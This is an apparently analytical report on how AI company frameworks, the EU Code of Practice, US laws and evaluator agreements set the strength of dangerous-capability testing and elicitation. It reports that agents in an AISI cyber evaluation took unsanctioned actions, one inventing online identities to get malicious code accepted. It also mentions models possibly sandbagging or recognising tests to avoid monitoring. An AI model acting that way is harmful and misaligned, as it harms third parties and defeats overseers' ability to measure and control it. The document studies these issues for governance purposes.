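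These rules also only partly covered two important areas. Anthropic set no formal threshold for cyberattacks, the field with the best evidence that elicitation changes results. It promised to test for that ability, but could do so before or after release. For automated AI research, Anthropic could rule out both thresholds by showing that a model could not do a wide range of software tasks that take a person two to eight hours. This worked well for weak models but was little use for Claude Opus 4.6, whose time horizon was already longer than eight hours.

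### Why Anthropic rewrote the policy

Version 3.0 replaced this system in February 2026. Anthropic explained that models had come close to its thresholds and it could not tell whether they had passed them. Its models did well on most of the biology tests that were quick and easy to run, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but these results did not show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial that Anthropic supported also gave ambiguous results, partly because more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

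More elicitation helps evaluators find out whether a model could score higher, but it does little to clarify what a score already near the top means for someone working in a laboratory.

Anthropic also gave reasons unrelated to measurement. It doubted that one company could implement the strictest safeguards alone, and cited a RAND report's assessment that the highest level of security for model weights is not currently possible. It also argued that if careful companies stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would determine the pace of development. Governments had also acted more slowly than it had hoped.

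The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. In version 3.4, effective July 2026, Anthropic says it cannot give very specific detail in advance about which evaluations will decide whether a model has passed a threshold. It asks developers to make a strong argument for safety and accepts that companies may disagree about what a good argument is.

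| | Version 1.0 (2023) | Version 2.1 (2025) | Version 3.4 (2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choice of tests | Specified in advance | Chosen for each assessment, with reasons | Not specified |
| Elicitation effort | 1 percent of compute | Enough to extrapolate to realistic attackers, with basic fine-tuning as a minimum | "Significant effort" to investigate the case for risk |
| Margin | Sixfold buffer | Room for widely accessible improvements | No figure or general rule |
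| Timing | Three months or 4× effective compute | Six months or 4× effective compute | A Risk Report every three to six months |

### What version 3.4 still requires

Version 3.4 has no equivalent of the earlier elicitation standard. It does not require Anthropic to test a model variant without safety training, to fine-tune it or to match the efforts of a realistic attacker. Anthropic did more than the policy requires in September 2026, when it tested a helpful-only variant of Mythos 5.1, but a later team could do less without breaking the policy.

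The thresholds contain some of the missing detail. The one for novel weapons describes a team with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs from leading programmes. The model would have to let that team do without a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds. Anthropic suggests comparing the result with what the team could do using only the best AI models of 2023. This gives testers a baseline that does not rise with each new model, but it does not set how hard they should try to elicit the new model's abilities.

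The three-to-six-month interval applies to reporting, not to retesting. Each Risk Report must cover all publicly deployed models and include the evaluations that informed Anthropic's assessment, but the policy does not require those evaluations to be new. A report could repeat last year's score for an older model, even if elicitation methods had improved a great deal since then.

Anthropic also promises to publish an analysis between Risk Reports if it publicly releases a model significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed, or if it finds that a model in internal use could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than those already analysed. Neither condition clearly covers a released model that turns out to be more capable than its original tests showed, so analysis of such a discovery might wait for the next Risk Report. Version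 2 covered this case more directly, because six months of improvements in methods was enough to trigger new tests of an existing model.

Anthropic has so far kept to the interval between Risk Reports, publishing its first in February 2026 and its second on 14 August. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* that the second covered the period to 15 July. That was 30 days before publication, the longest gap the policy allows.

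Capability determinations also have fewer consequences than they did. Anthropic plans to maintain or improve its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons, so a low score on a new model would not release it from that plan. The most important determination is whether a model has passed the threshold for automated AI research. If it has, Anthropic must get outside review of a Risk Report when the public version leaves out important information. In that case, Anthropic has also committed to delay development if it has a clear lead and cannot make a strong case that catastrophic risk is contained.

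Anthropic has repeatedly revised its threshold for automated AI research. Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) used a working definition: a model that could compress two years of AI progress from the 2018–2024 period into one. Under version 3.4, a model meets the threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed for reasons that plausibly include automated research. Anthropic added that a steady rate of progress would not count, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI tools.

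That clarification became relevant in November 2026, when, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*, METR published findings that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI. If METR was comparing progress with and without AI help, as that description suggests, the result alone would not pass the threshold. Anthropic would also need to see or expect progress at double the earlier rate.

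The threshold for novel weapons changed in May 2026, with a mixed effect on how hard it is to meet. The old threshold required a model that could significantly help an expert-backed team, while the new one requires a model that could replace a rare specialist, which seems harder to meet. But the old threshold covered damage far beyond that of COVID-19, and the new one includes damage comparable to it. The rule-out for Mythos 5.1 in September used the new threshold, so anyone comparing it with an earlier rule-out would have to allow for the change in the threshold as well as any change in the tests.

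### The case against the rewrite

Nathan Calvin, a policy advocate, has accused Anthropic of abandoning its unilateral commitments to slow down or stop when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. thezvi's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* reproduces a list of criticisms that includes this charge. Calvin also objected to Anthropic's separate compliance framework, which he said was weaker and had no binding provisions on the internal use of models.

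The texts largely support him on the main point. Under version 2.1, if Anthropic could not implement the required safeguards or equivalent interim measures, it had to withdraw the model, or delete the weights if the problem was security. It also had to pause training comparable models until its security was good enough. In version 3.4, the commitments to delay depend on what competitors are doing or on how far ahead Anthropic is. In other cases, Anthropic says it would strongly consider a pause, which leaves the decision to the company.

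This also affects testing. Under the old rule, doubt automatically led to stronger safeguards, so a company that wanted lighter ones had to produce strong evidence that its model was safe. Under version 3.4, doubt is one factor in an overall risk assessment, which the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer can approve. If the argument relies heavily on the claim that Anthropic adds little to the risk from other developers, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must also approve it. However, the old rule also gave a company that feared the consequences of a high score a reason not to test too thoroughly.

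Anthropic has taken cautious steps that the policy did not require. In November 2026, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had delayed the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks to work on safety and security. The Straits Times also reports that he introduced a 14-day wait before a new frontier model can help improve future ones, though he had recommended 60 to 90 days. These steps count in Anthropic's favour, but they don't answer Calvin's objection, which was about what Anthropic has committed to do.

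The August Risk Report contains evidence for both sides. Anthropic disclosed that its biological-weapons classifiers had not run on traffic through its human feedback platforms between May 2025 and April 2026. Roughly 50,000 people had access and produced about 133 million exchanges. Constantin reports that the setting that switched off the classifiers also switched off logging, and that many of the outside vendors who vetted these people could not have screened out someone trying to make a known weapon.

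Anthropic later used another model to search the affected conversations, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. The search therefore found little sign of misuse. But an approach that puts less weight on whether a model has passed a threshold, because safeguards will apply either way, depends on those safeguards running. The public did learn about the failure, because Anthropic now publishes these reports.

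Anthropic also still relies on inability arguments. A main claim of its *Risk Report* (2026) is that its models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. The report lists as a limitation that Anthropic may be underestimating these capabilities and how often models recognise tests. Kumari adds in *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable* that Anthropic considers its measures of test recognition imperfect and that a model might underperform to avoid closer monitoring. Requiring more spending on elicitation would not remove this doubt, although fine-tuning might reduce it.

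### OpenAI's reference to the best available methods

Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the strength of testing depends on the methods available at the time. OpenAI says it tries to approximate what the attacker in its threat model could extract, using the most capable system settings, a model variant that rarely refuses, and the best current scaffolds. If it plans to release the weights, it also considers fine-tuning. It treats the result of any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what the model may do in real use.

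OpenAI's wording sets a moving reference, which follows the best method as methods improve. A fixed reference, such as Anthropic's 1 percent of compute, stays the same until someone changes it. OpenAI's wording is less likely to become outdated, but it gives outsiders less to check. It also leaves open who decides which scaffold is best, and whether a method counts as available if only another laboratory has it.

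When OpenAI tested gpt-oss, it declined to apply a stronger scaffold to all the evaluations. This may have been a sensible use of its time, but it is hard to reconcile with a plain reading of "best available". The framework has no rule for deciding when a better method is worth the effort, which leaves OpenAI considerable discretion.

The framework is also vague about what follows from calling a result a lower bound. OpenAI says it accounts for the uncertainty and reassesses its evaluations as needed, but it gives no margin or retest interval. The framework doesn't specify, for example, how far below the indicative mark Astra's score on the viral-shell test had to be. The Safety Advisory Group, the internal panel that reviewed gpt-oss, makes a recommendation, and OpenAI's leadership decides.

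In August 2026, after its agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during an evaluation, OpenAI announced that it would rewrite the framework. Its September determination about Astra still used the existing Critical level.

### Four other companies

Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon published new or revised frameworks in February 2025. The table describes the February versions. Google DeepMind revised its framework again that September.

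| Company | What the text set | What it left to judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind | Early-warning tests, with an alert level meant to give notice before a model reaches the threshold; scaffolds and other additions that people are likely to build | Size of the margin, budget and exact interval |
| Meta | Threat scenarios; a halt to development if a model would uniquely enable one and Meta could not reduce the risk | Elicitation budget and margin |
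| Microsoft | Fine-tuning, prompting, scaffolds and tools; effort extrapolated to the resources of the relevant attackers; a check at least every six months | How to extrapolate, and how much budget to use |
| Amazon | Tests of a model's maximum capability; a retest before major updates that could increase it | Methods, budget and any calendar interval |

Microsoft's wording is the most specific of the four about elicitation, and it resembles Anthropic's version 2. Microsoft's six-month check is meant to catch progress in fine-tuning and tools, so it applies even when the model stays the same. Amazon retests only when it updates the model, so it would miss a new scaffold that someone else built.

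Google DeepMind's framework changed much as Anthropic's did. In the first version, from May 2024, the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of progress in fine-tuning. In the February 2025 version, it referred to regular testing.

### What the companies report

A vague framework would matter less if companies described their tests well enough for others to judge them. In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, found that only three of the seven companies it assessed (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind) reported substantive tests for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks. Its index included an indicator for elicitation, but outsiders can judge little about elicitation at a company that reports no substantive tests.

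Recent system cards from Anthropic and OpenAI allow a partial judgement of the testing. Both companies disclosed scores close to the thresholds they had set and gave some idea of how much refusals affected the results. OpenAI's gpt-oss study still gives the fullest account of elicitation strength, even though it omits the biology thresholds.

*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an outside assessment, supports Anthropic's conclusion that the model probably does not cross the threshold for novel weapons. But the reviewers find that the determination relies too heavily on subjective, time-consuming evaluations by a few experts, and they suspect poor elicitation in one of the automated tests. They could assess Anthropic's reasoning from public evidence, but they could not rerun that test with a stronger method.

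Reviewers with access to private documents can face similar limits. METR reviewed the misalignment section of the August Risk Report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes this work as relatively lightweight and based solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could veto publication or redact any part, but it made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions. These terms were still tighter than version 3.4's terms for a full external review, which let reviewers publish anything that is not confidential. METR expected different terms in future, and in October Anthropic agreed to independent assessment of its models and safety practices.

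## What do laws and agreements with outside evaluators require?

A company can't change a law or a contract on its own, as it can its safety framework. Laws and contracts could therefore fix the testing details that company frameworks leave open, but so far they do so only in part. The European Union's Code of Practice requires state-of-the-art elicitation but lets the developer set most of the numbers. US state laws mainly hold developers to what they have published themselves. Agreements with outside evaluators deal more with what the evaluators may see and publish than with how hard anyone has to test.

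### The EU's elicitation standard

The EU's AI Act places extra duties on companies that provide general-purpose models with "systemic risk", which are roughly the most capable models and those that could cause large-scale harm. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, published in July 2025, describes one way to meet those duties. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control over a model; and harmful manipulation.

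The Code starts from the principle that signatories will often need at least state-of-the-art methods, unless they can conclusively rule out a risk with less advanced ones. It defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, which goes beyond best practice, meaning the methods that providers accept as best at a given time. The standard therefore changes as the field advances, and a developer can't defend a weak test by pointing out that its competitors run the same one.

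The exception for less advanced methods makes sense for a model that is nowhere near a threshold. If a model can't write working code, a developer doesn't need an expensive fine-tuning experiment to show that it can't carry out dangerous cyberattacks. The exception is hard to use near a threshold, because a weak test is conclusive only if the developer already has a good idea of what a stronger one would show. For example, a basic test would be hard to call conclusive if the score were as close to the mark as Astra's on the viral-shell test.

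Appendix 3.2 of the Code requires signatories to use at least state-of-the-art elicitation techniques, to minimise the risk that testers elicit too little and the risk that the model deceives them, for example by sandbagging. It lists run-time computation, rate limits, scaffolds, tools, fine-tuning and prompts as examples of what testers can adjust. At a minimum, testers must match the elicitation abilities of the misusers in the developer's risk scenarios and the way people are expected to use the model.

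The developer writes the scenarios that determine how demanding the first minimum is. The Code requires an "appropriate" number of them, in appropriate detail. A developer that imagines a lone novice can therefore test less than one that imagines a well-funded group. The Code gives a more specific description of attackers in its rules on protecting model weights, where it treats outside attackers who do not work for a state as comparable to ten experienced professionals who spend several months and up to €1 million on one operation, with attack infrastructure already in place. Developers could use that description for their elicitation tests, but they are not required to.

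The second minimum is easier to check. If a developer plans to give a model certain tools or a scaffold in its products, the tests need equivalent ones. The same applies to tools that people already use with similar models, if the developer knows about them and can't rule out similar use of the new model. ARC Prize's Standard harness would probably fail this requirement for Astra, since OpenAI's products preserve the model's private reasoning and the harness does not. Testers would have to use something closer to the Provider Adapter.

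Under Appendix 3.4, testers should have access to the version of the model with the fewest safeguards and, where appropriate, to its internal activity. They also need enough computation for long, parallel and repeated runs, and enough engineering help to find the bugs and refusals that artificially lower scores. The appendix gives at least 20 business days as an appropriate period for most risks and methods. It gives no other numbers, such as a token budget, a number of attempts or a minimum amount of fine-tuning.

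Much can depend on whether the computation is "adequate", which has to be argued case by case. A developer that stopped at 10 million tokens could say that most published tests use no more than that, while a critic could point to AISI's simulated network attack, which no model completed on so small a budget. The critic would have the better argument, because the Code refers to the forefront of the field rather than common practice.

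The Code also requires signatories to include a margin when they decide whether a risk is acceptable. The margin must account for under-elicitation, improvements in capability after the assessment, and the accuracy of similar past assessments. Accounting for past accuracy gives developers a reason to record how often later tests contradicted their earlier conclusions, and anyone estimating the probability that a rule-out is correct would need that record. The Code requires the margin to suit the risk but does not specify how large it should be.

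The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares Appendix 3.2 with what eight companies reported about particular models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek's R1. One entry lists flexible token limits in cyber tests and results over five attempts in some weapons tests. The comparison can show which techniques a company reported using. To judge whether those techniques matched those of a realistic attacker, a reader would also need to know which attacker the company had in mind and what budget it gave its testers.

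### When a new elicitation method triggers an update

Before releasing a model, a company that has signed the European Commission's Code sends a Model Report to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that oversees these models. The report must explain why the risks are acceptable, how large a margin the company kept, and what foreseeable conditions would invalidate that explanation. It must also describe how the testers elicited the model's abilities and include at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant test.

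The signatory must update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation has been "materially undermined". The Code gives five examples of such grounds. In one, the model's capabilities have changed or will change materially, for instance through further training, new tools or more computation at run time. In another, developments have materially improved the state of the art in evaluation methods, weakened the link between the tests and real use, or otherwise suggested that the assessment was materially inaccurate.

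A new elicitation method can trigger an update even if the model's weights haven't changed. On a broad reading of the Code, any material improvement in evaluation methods requires an update. On a narrow reading, the improvement must also cast doubt on the particular report. The narrow reading seems better, because the Code presents such an improvement as an example of a reason to think the explanation has been undermined. A better scaffold gives no such reason if the model is too weak for any plausible scaffold to bring it near a threshold.

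It is also debatable whether elicitation counts as an "evaluation method", since the Code's examples are things like benchmarks, red-teaming and studies with human participants. The answer has limited importance, because the Code defines elicitation as work that enhances a model's capabilities so that testers can measure their full range, and it treats new tools and extra computation as ways for capabilities to change. A method not covered by one example would usually be covered by another, and the list is not exhaustive.

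The table applies the narrow reading to the invented model from earlier, which scored 35 percent against a threshold of 60.

| What happens after release | Is an update due? |
|---|---|
| A new scaffold raises this model's score to 62 percent | Yes, because the rule-out has failed |
| A new scaffold raises it to 55 percent | Probably, because 20 of the 25 points of margin are gone |
| A new scaffold raises it to 37 percent | Probably not |
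| A new scaffold adds 30 points to similar models, and nobody has retested this one | Probably, because a similar gain would take it past the threshold |
| The price of tokens falls so far that attackers can afford 100 times the tested budget | Probably, if the margin did not already allow for it |

In the fourth case, the company can't avoid the duty by declining to run the new test. The standard is reasonable grounds for belief, and a large gain on a similar model may provide them. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's gain with the Naptime scaffold would have been a strong reason to doubt other models' low scores at the time.

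The conditions that require a signatory to update its report also require a full new risk assessment, with elicitation at the current state of the art, although the signatory can keep any parts of the old assessment that are still appropriate. By requiring retesting, the rule goes further than version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, which sets an interval for reports but not for new tests.

If the company itself changes a model, for example by giving it new tools, it has to finish the assessment before the changed version goes on the market. If an outsider publishes a scaffold with the same effect, the company has no fixed deadline, only a "reasonable amount of time" after it becomes aware of the grounds for an update. The second case may be more urgent, because attackers can use the outsider's scaffold immediately.

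As a partial backstop, signatories must send the AI Office an updated report at least every six months for models that are among their most capable on the market. They are exempt if the model's capabilities, tendencies and means of acting have not changed since the last report, or if they will release a more capable model within a month. A company could argue that a model with the same weights has the same capabilities. That argument is weak if the model now has better tools or a larger budget, because the Code counts both as possible changes in capability. It is stronger if a new elicitation method exists only in a research paper. The six-month rule stops applying to a model once it is no longer among the company's most capable, even if people still use it.

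Signatories must also run lighter tests at trigger points they define themselves, and monitor the model for as long as it is on the market. As part of this monitoring, they must give an adequate number of independent evaluators free access to the most capable version on sale and to the corresponding version with the fewest safeguards. This may be the most useful provision for detecting elicitation gaps, since people outside the company have less reason to stop at a reassuring score. The company chooses the evaluators but must publish its selection criteria.

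All of these duties become lighter for a model that counts as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference on suitable lightweight benchmarks, apart from negligible or harmless differences, and must have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. This avoids pointless repetition, but it makes one determination depend on another, as the rule-out for gpt-oss depended on the one for o3. A model that was on the market before the Code came out can serve as the reference if the company knows enough about it and has no other reason to think its risks unacceptable, even if it was never tested to the Code's standard. If a reference model loses its status, for example because a stronger method shows that it was dangerous, the company has six months to find another reference or assess the dependent model in full.

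### The Code and the AI Act

The Code is optional, but Article 55 of the AI Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. A company that doesn't sign the Code still has to show that it complies with the Act in some other way. Even for companies that sign, the Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

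The Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Commission's power to enforce them began on 2 August 2026. The Commission can now request information, demand access to a model and have a model recalled. Access matters most for elicitation, because the Commission's experts could then apply a stronger method themselves instead of relying on the company's account of a weaker one.

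The AI Office receives the Model Reports without redactions, apart from any that national security law requires. The public gets only a summary, and only if publication is necessary to assess or reduce the risks. The summary must describe the results of the risk assessment at a high level but need not give the token budget or the scaffold. Two signatories could therefore interpret "state of the art" very differently without outsiders noticing. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, suggests that the safety chapter may indicate the norms that will shape expectations worldwide. If so, the AI Office's interpretation of "state of the art" will matter outside Europe too. That is a good reason for the Office to publish examples of testing that it considered too weak.

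### State laws in the US

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a framework and follow it, but does not set how strong their capability testing must be. The framework must describe how the company defines and assesses its capability thresholds, how it uses outside evaluators, and what would make it update the framework. The company must review the framework at least once a year and publish a summary of its catastrophic risk assessments when it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, was amended to take much the same approach.

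Under this kind of law, a company can comply by promising little elicitation and doing what it promised. The law mainly matters when a company breaks its promises. A regulator can now act if a company leaves out elicitation techniques that its published framework required, as Anthropic did in some of its early evaluations. But this also gives lawyers a reason to remove specific promises from the framework, because a commitment to use 50 million tokens per task is easier to break, and to prove broken, than a commitment to "appropriate" testing.

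How much Illinois's SB 315 or any later state law adds will depend on the standard it applies. If auditors check a developer only against its own framework, they can find that it skipped a promised test, but they have no basis for objecting that the test was too weak. They would need an external standard, such as the one in the EU's Code, to make that objection.

### What evaluators' agreements settle

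A contract between a developer and an evaluator could be much more specific than a statute. It could name the model version, the safeguards to switch off, the amount of fine-tuning and the budget. The publicly known terms cover only some of these details.

In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic signed agreements with the US AI Safety Institute, part of the Commerce Department. FedScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic enter AI agreements with US AI Safety Institute* reports that the institute would get access to major new models before and after release and work with the companies on evaluation and reducing risks. Access after release lets testers try methods that did not exist at launch. The announced terms did not cover which variants the institute would receive, whether it could fine-tune them, or what a company had to do if a later test contradicted an earlier one.

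The closest arrangement so far is the one Anthropic made with METR in October 2026. Six METR employees have company laptops, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents and practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly dispute a redaction if it doesn't reveal the withheld information. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* reports that Anthropic is encouraging its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks.

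This is a large change from METR's earlier reviews, whose publication OpenAI and Anthropic could block. Reuters reported, in a story carried by NDTV, that both companies had sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they feared that findings could reveal trade secrets.

METR still has no access to customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture. Not knowing the architecture could limit what METR can conclude. METR judged GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to be only an incremental development of GPT-5 partly because the architecture had no risk-relevant changes. To reason the same way from one Anthropic model to the next, METR would have to take Anthropic's word about the architecture or leave that evidence out.

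The table compares the publicly reported terms of these agreements with what the EU's Code requires signatories to give external evaluators.

| Term | EU Code | US institute, 2024 | METR at Anthropic, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model version | Most capable version on the market, for evaluators who test after release | Major new models, before and after release | Not specified; access is similar to that of Anthropic's risk teams |
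| Safeguards switched off | Version with the fewest safeguards | Not reported | Not reported |
| Fine-tuning | Among the suggested methods, but not a separate right | Not reported | Not reported |
| Time | At least 20 business days suits most tests before release | Not reported | Not reported |
| Computing budget | "Adequate" | Not reported | Not reported |
| Retesting | Access continues after release | Access continues after release | Not reported |
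| Publication | For evaluators who test after release and follow the rules, normally no delay beyond 30 business days | Not reported | No veto, narrow redactions |

METR's staff may well be able to use helpful-only models or run large tests, since Anthropic's own teams do. But that access may depend on the goodwill of colleagues, because the reported terms do not establish a right to it. If Anthropic ran short of computing power and cut METR's allocation, outsiders could not tell from those terms whether it had broken the agreement. METR has promised to describe the scope, access and limitations of its work in its report, which would at least reveal such a cut afterwards.

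Anthropic is creating three tiers of access for outside evaluators, and most will have less access than METR, which is so far the only one in the third tier. Evaluators in the first tier carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those in the second receive more information and can publish without approval, though Anthropic can make redactions, which they can challenge. SecureBio, the biosecurity nonprofit that also reviewed OpenAI's gpt-oss study, is in the first tier, where it is examining the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. It is the organisation best placed to question Anthropic's biological determinations, but it needs Anthropic's approval to publish what it finds. Anthropic has said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after this review.

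### Embedded evaluators and the White House accord

Anthropic's arrangement with METR follows Dario Amodei's pledge in September 2026 to place independent evaluators inside the company. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, quickly endorsed the idea, and OpenAI promised something similar. An embedded evaluator can watch a model's training, talk to staff and examine decisions that never appear in a system card, which should make weak elicitation easier to discover. For example, an evaluator who can read the records of failed runs might notice that a bug caused half of them, or that a team left out a standard technique for lack of time.

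The pledges do not oblige anyone to run stronger tests when an embedded evaluator finds weak ones. Funding is also unsettled. Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, with Accenture's AI business, Faculty, leading the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly, and that Anthropic and Accenture have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant commercial business with the companies they assess, and Accenture does not appear to meet that condition. Anthropic is also discussing pilots with nonprofits that would use their own funding.

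The concern about money is particularly relevant to elicitation. Falsifying a result is a serious risk for an evaluator, but stopping after a reasonable-looking effort carries almost no risk, because nobody can easily prove that another month of work would have found more. A commercial relationship could therefore weaken a test even if nobody does anything they consider dishonest.

OpenAI was still finalising contracts with its outside assessors in October, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). It had recently dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. Two of them believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with third-party evaluators, which OpenAI disputed. Evaluators who rely on conversations with staff learn less if employees are afraid to talk. A contract could address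 this by stating what employees may tell evaluators, and METR has proposed that developers allow private interviews with staff.

On 29 September 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a voluntary accord at the White House. According to CNBC, it encourages companies to "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator". This wording doesn't specify what the auditor should measure or how hard it should try to elicit a model's capabilities. CNBC also notes that it is still unresolved who pays the evaluators, how much access they get and to whom they report. Under the accord as reported, a company could comply by hiring a firm to repeat the company's own tests with the same settings.

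### How much assurance an audit gives

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose four AI Assurance Levels that would make such differences visible by indicating how confident readers can be in an auditor's conclusion. They consider level 1 the best of current practice. At this level, auditors accept most of what the company tells them without checking it, and work for a few weeks or months. At level 2, auditors spend months gathering direct evidence and check that the model they are examining is the one the company has deployed. At level 3, they have access to everything relevant and monitor the company for years. Level 4 is meant to withstand determined and well-resourced cheating, and draws on the verification of arms control treaties.

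They recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They consider the two higher levels not yet feasible. They estimate that a level 1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a level 2 audit $1 million or more, but they call these figures very uncertain.

Brundage and colleagues list "capabilities requiring sophisticated elicitation" among the things a level 1 audit can't detect. This is a significant gap in a recommended minimum. A company could pass a level 1 audit of its dangerous-capability tests even if its model had a dangerous capability that a good scaffold would reveal. The audit report would be accurate, but it wouldn't support ruling out the capability, because the auditors wouldn't have checked for it.

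Moving to level 2 offers limited help. In the sample conclusion for that level, the auditors state that they independently reproduced the company's capability evaluations and confirmed that it had followed its release procedure. Reproducing an evaluation shows that the company reported its score honestly, but if the original test used a poor scaffold, the reproduction will use it too. The levels mainly measure protection against error and deception by the company, and an honest company can still under-elicit its model. Brundage and colleagues partly address this elsewhere in the paper. They want auditors to be able to choose their own metrics, and they note that an upper bound on risk requires testing versions without safeguards. An audit report could give the elicitation strength separately from the assurance level, so that readers would know both how far to trust the score and how well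 it reflects the model's capabilities.

Their proposal for keeping audits current is closer to what a capability determination needs. Each finding would list the conditions it depends on, such as the model version, safety settings and form of deployment. If one of these changed materially, the finding would automatically lapse or drop to a lower status until someone reviewed it. This improves on the EU's update rule because the old conclusion would lose its force without anyone having to decide that an update was due.

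The elicitation method could be one of the conditions. For instance, a finding might hold only until someone publishes a scaffold that raises scores on an agreed benchmark by more than 10 points. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge that there is no consensus yet on how large a change in capability should require a new certificate. The threshold would have to be high enough that findings don't lapse every few weeks, but low enough that the condition is still useful.

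### When test conditions become weaker

Most of these rules are based on the assumption that testing methods improve over time. In 2026, however, the UK's AISI, a government evaluator, had to restrict one of its own methods. Two of its choices in cyber tests had made the elicitation stronger. It had been giving agents live internet access so that they could find and use their own tools, as a real attacker would. It had also switched off the models' cyber classifiers, which are safeguards against misuse, to measure the models' underlying ability.

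Between 25 and 28 July, AISI ran one such evaluation 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, an agent took action against real people or organisations on the internet. Business Standard's *AISI Finds Claude, GPT-5.6 Sol Took Unsanctioned Action in AI Test* describes the most serious case, in which an agent invented several online identities to persuade the maintainer of a public software project to accept malicious code. A human reviewer rejected the code. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

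The AI Security Institute (AISI) paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, AISI concluded that testers should have to justify internet access instead of getting it by default. It also decided that monitors should watch each run and block actions outside the agreed scope as they happen. On 1 October, AISI announced in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that these changes were in place and that it could resume most of its evaluations.

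The restrictions were clearly justified, because testers should not let a model attack real people to find out whether it can. But they may lower scores, since an agent that can't download a tool may fail a task it would have completed in July, and a monitor may stop a run that was about to succeed. Testers can partly offset this by supplying common tools in advance or building a simulated internet. These measures would not fully test an agent's ability to find an obscure tool by itself, and a capable model might recognise a simulation.

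The incident also shows that the EU's Code can conflict with safe testing. Signatories have to match the elicitation abilities of relevant attackers, nearly all of whom have internet access. A developer that withholds internet access for safety reasons should therefore estimate how much this lowers measured capability and keep a larger margin. It could do so by comparing scores on a set of harmless tasks run with and without access.

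Without such a comparison, results from before and after the change are easy to misread. If Mythos 5 did worse on the same cyber range in October than in July only because the testers had taken away some of its tools, the model might look safer, but the July result would still be the better evidence of what an attacker could do with it.

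## How have other fields handled tests that become more sensitive?

Food regulators, anti-doping agencies and security certifiers also issue negative findings that a better test can later contradict. Their rules are older than any AI framework, and regulators have revised some of them as testing improved.

### "No residue" in US food law

Since 1958, US law has required companies to show that a new food additive is safe. Under the law's Delaney Clause, no additive counts as safe in any amount if it is "found to induce cancer when ingested by man or animal". The Justice Department's *The Food and Drug Administration's Discretion to Approve Methods of Detection* (1995) cites two appeals court rulings that the government could not exempt an additive on the grounds that its risk was trivial.

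The clause also applied to animal drugs such as diethylstilbestrol (DES), which causes cancer but leaves an animal's body quickly. In 1962, Congress added a proviso that let farmers put such a drug in feed if it did not harm the animals and if "no residue of the additive will be found" in food from them, by methods the government had approved in regulations.

Under this wording, a drug's legality depends on what an approved test finds, which may differ from what is in the meat. Arthur Flemming, the health secretary whose department drafted the proviso, wanted companies and inspectors to know which test would count. Some witnesses before Congress feared officials would keep looking for more sensitive tests and cancel old approvals. Flemming promised to keep an adequate method until "new scientific developments clearly demonstrate the need" for another.

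Representative Leonor Sullivan had the opposite worry, that new tests too often reveal a residue after the damage is done. The government had already spent $10 million removing hormone-treated chickens from the market after learning that a supposedly safe drug left residues in their skin. The House rejected her attempt to delete the proviso.

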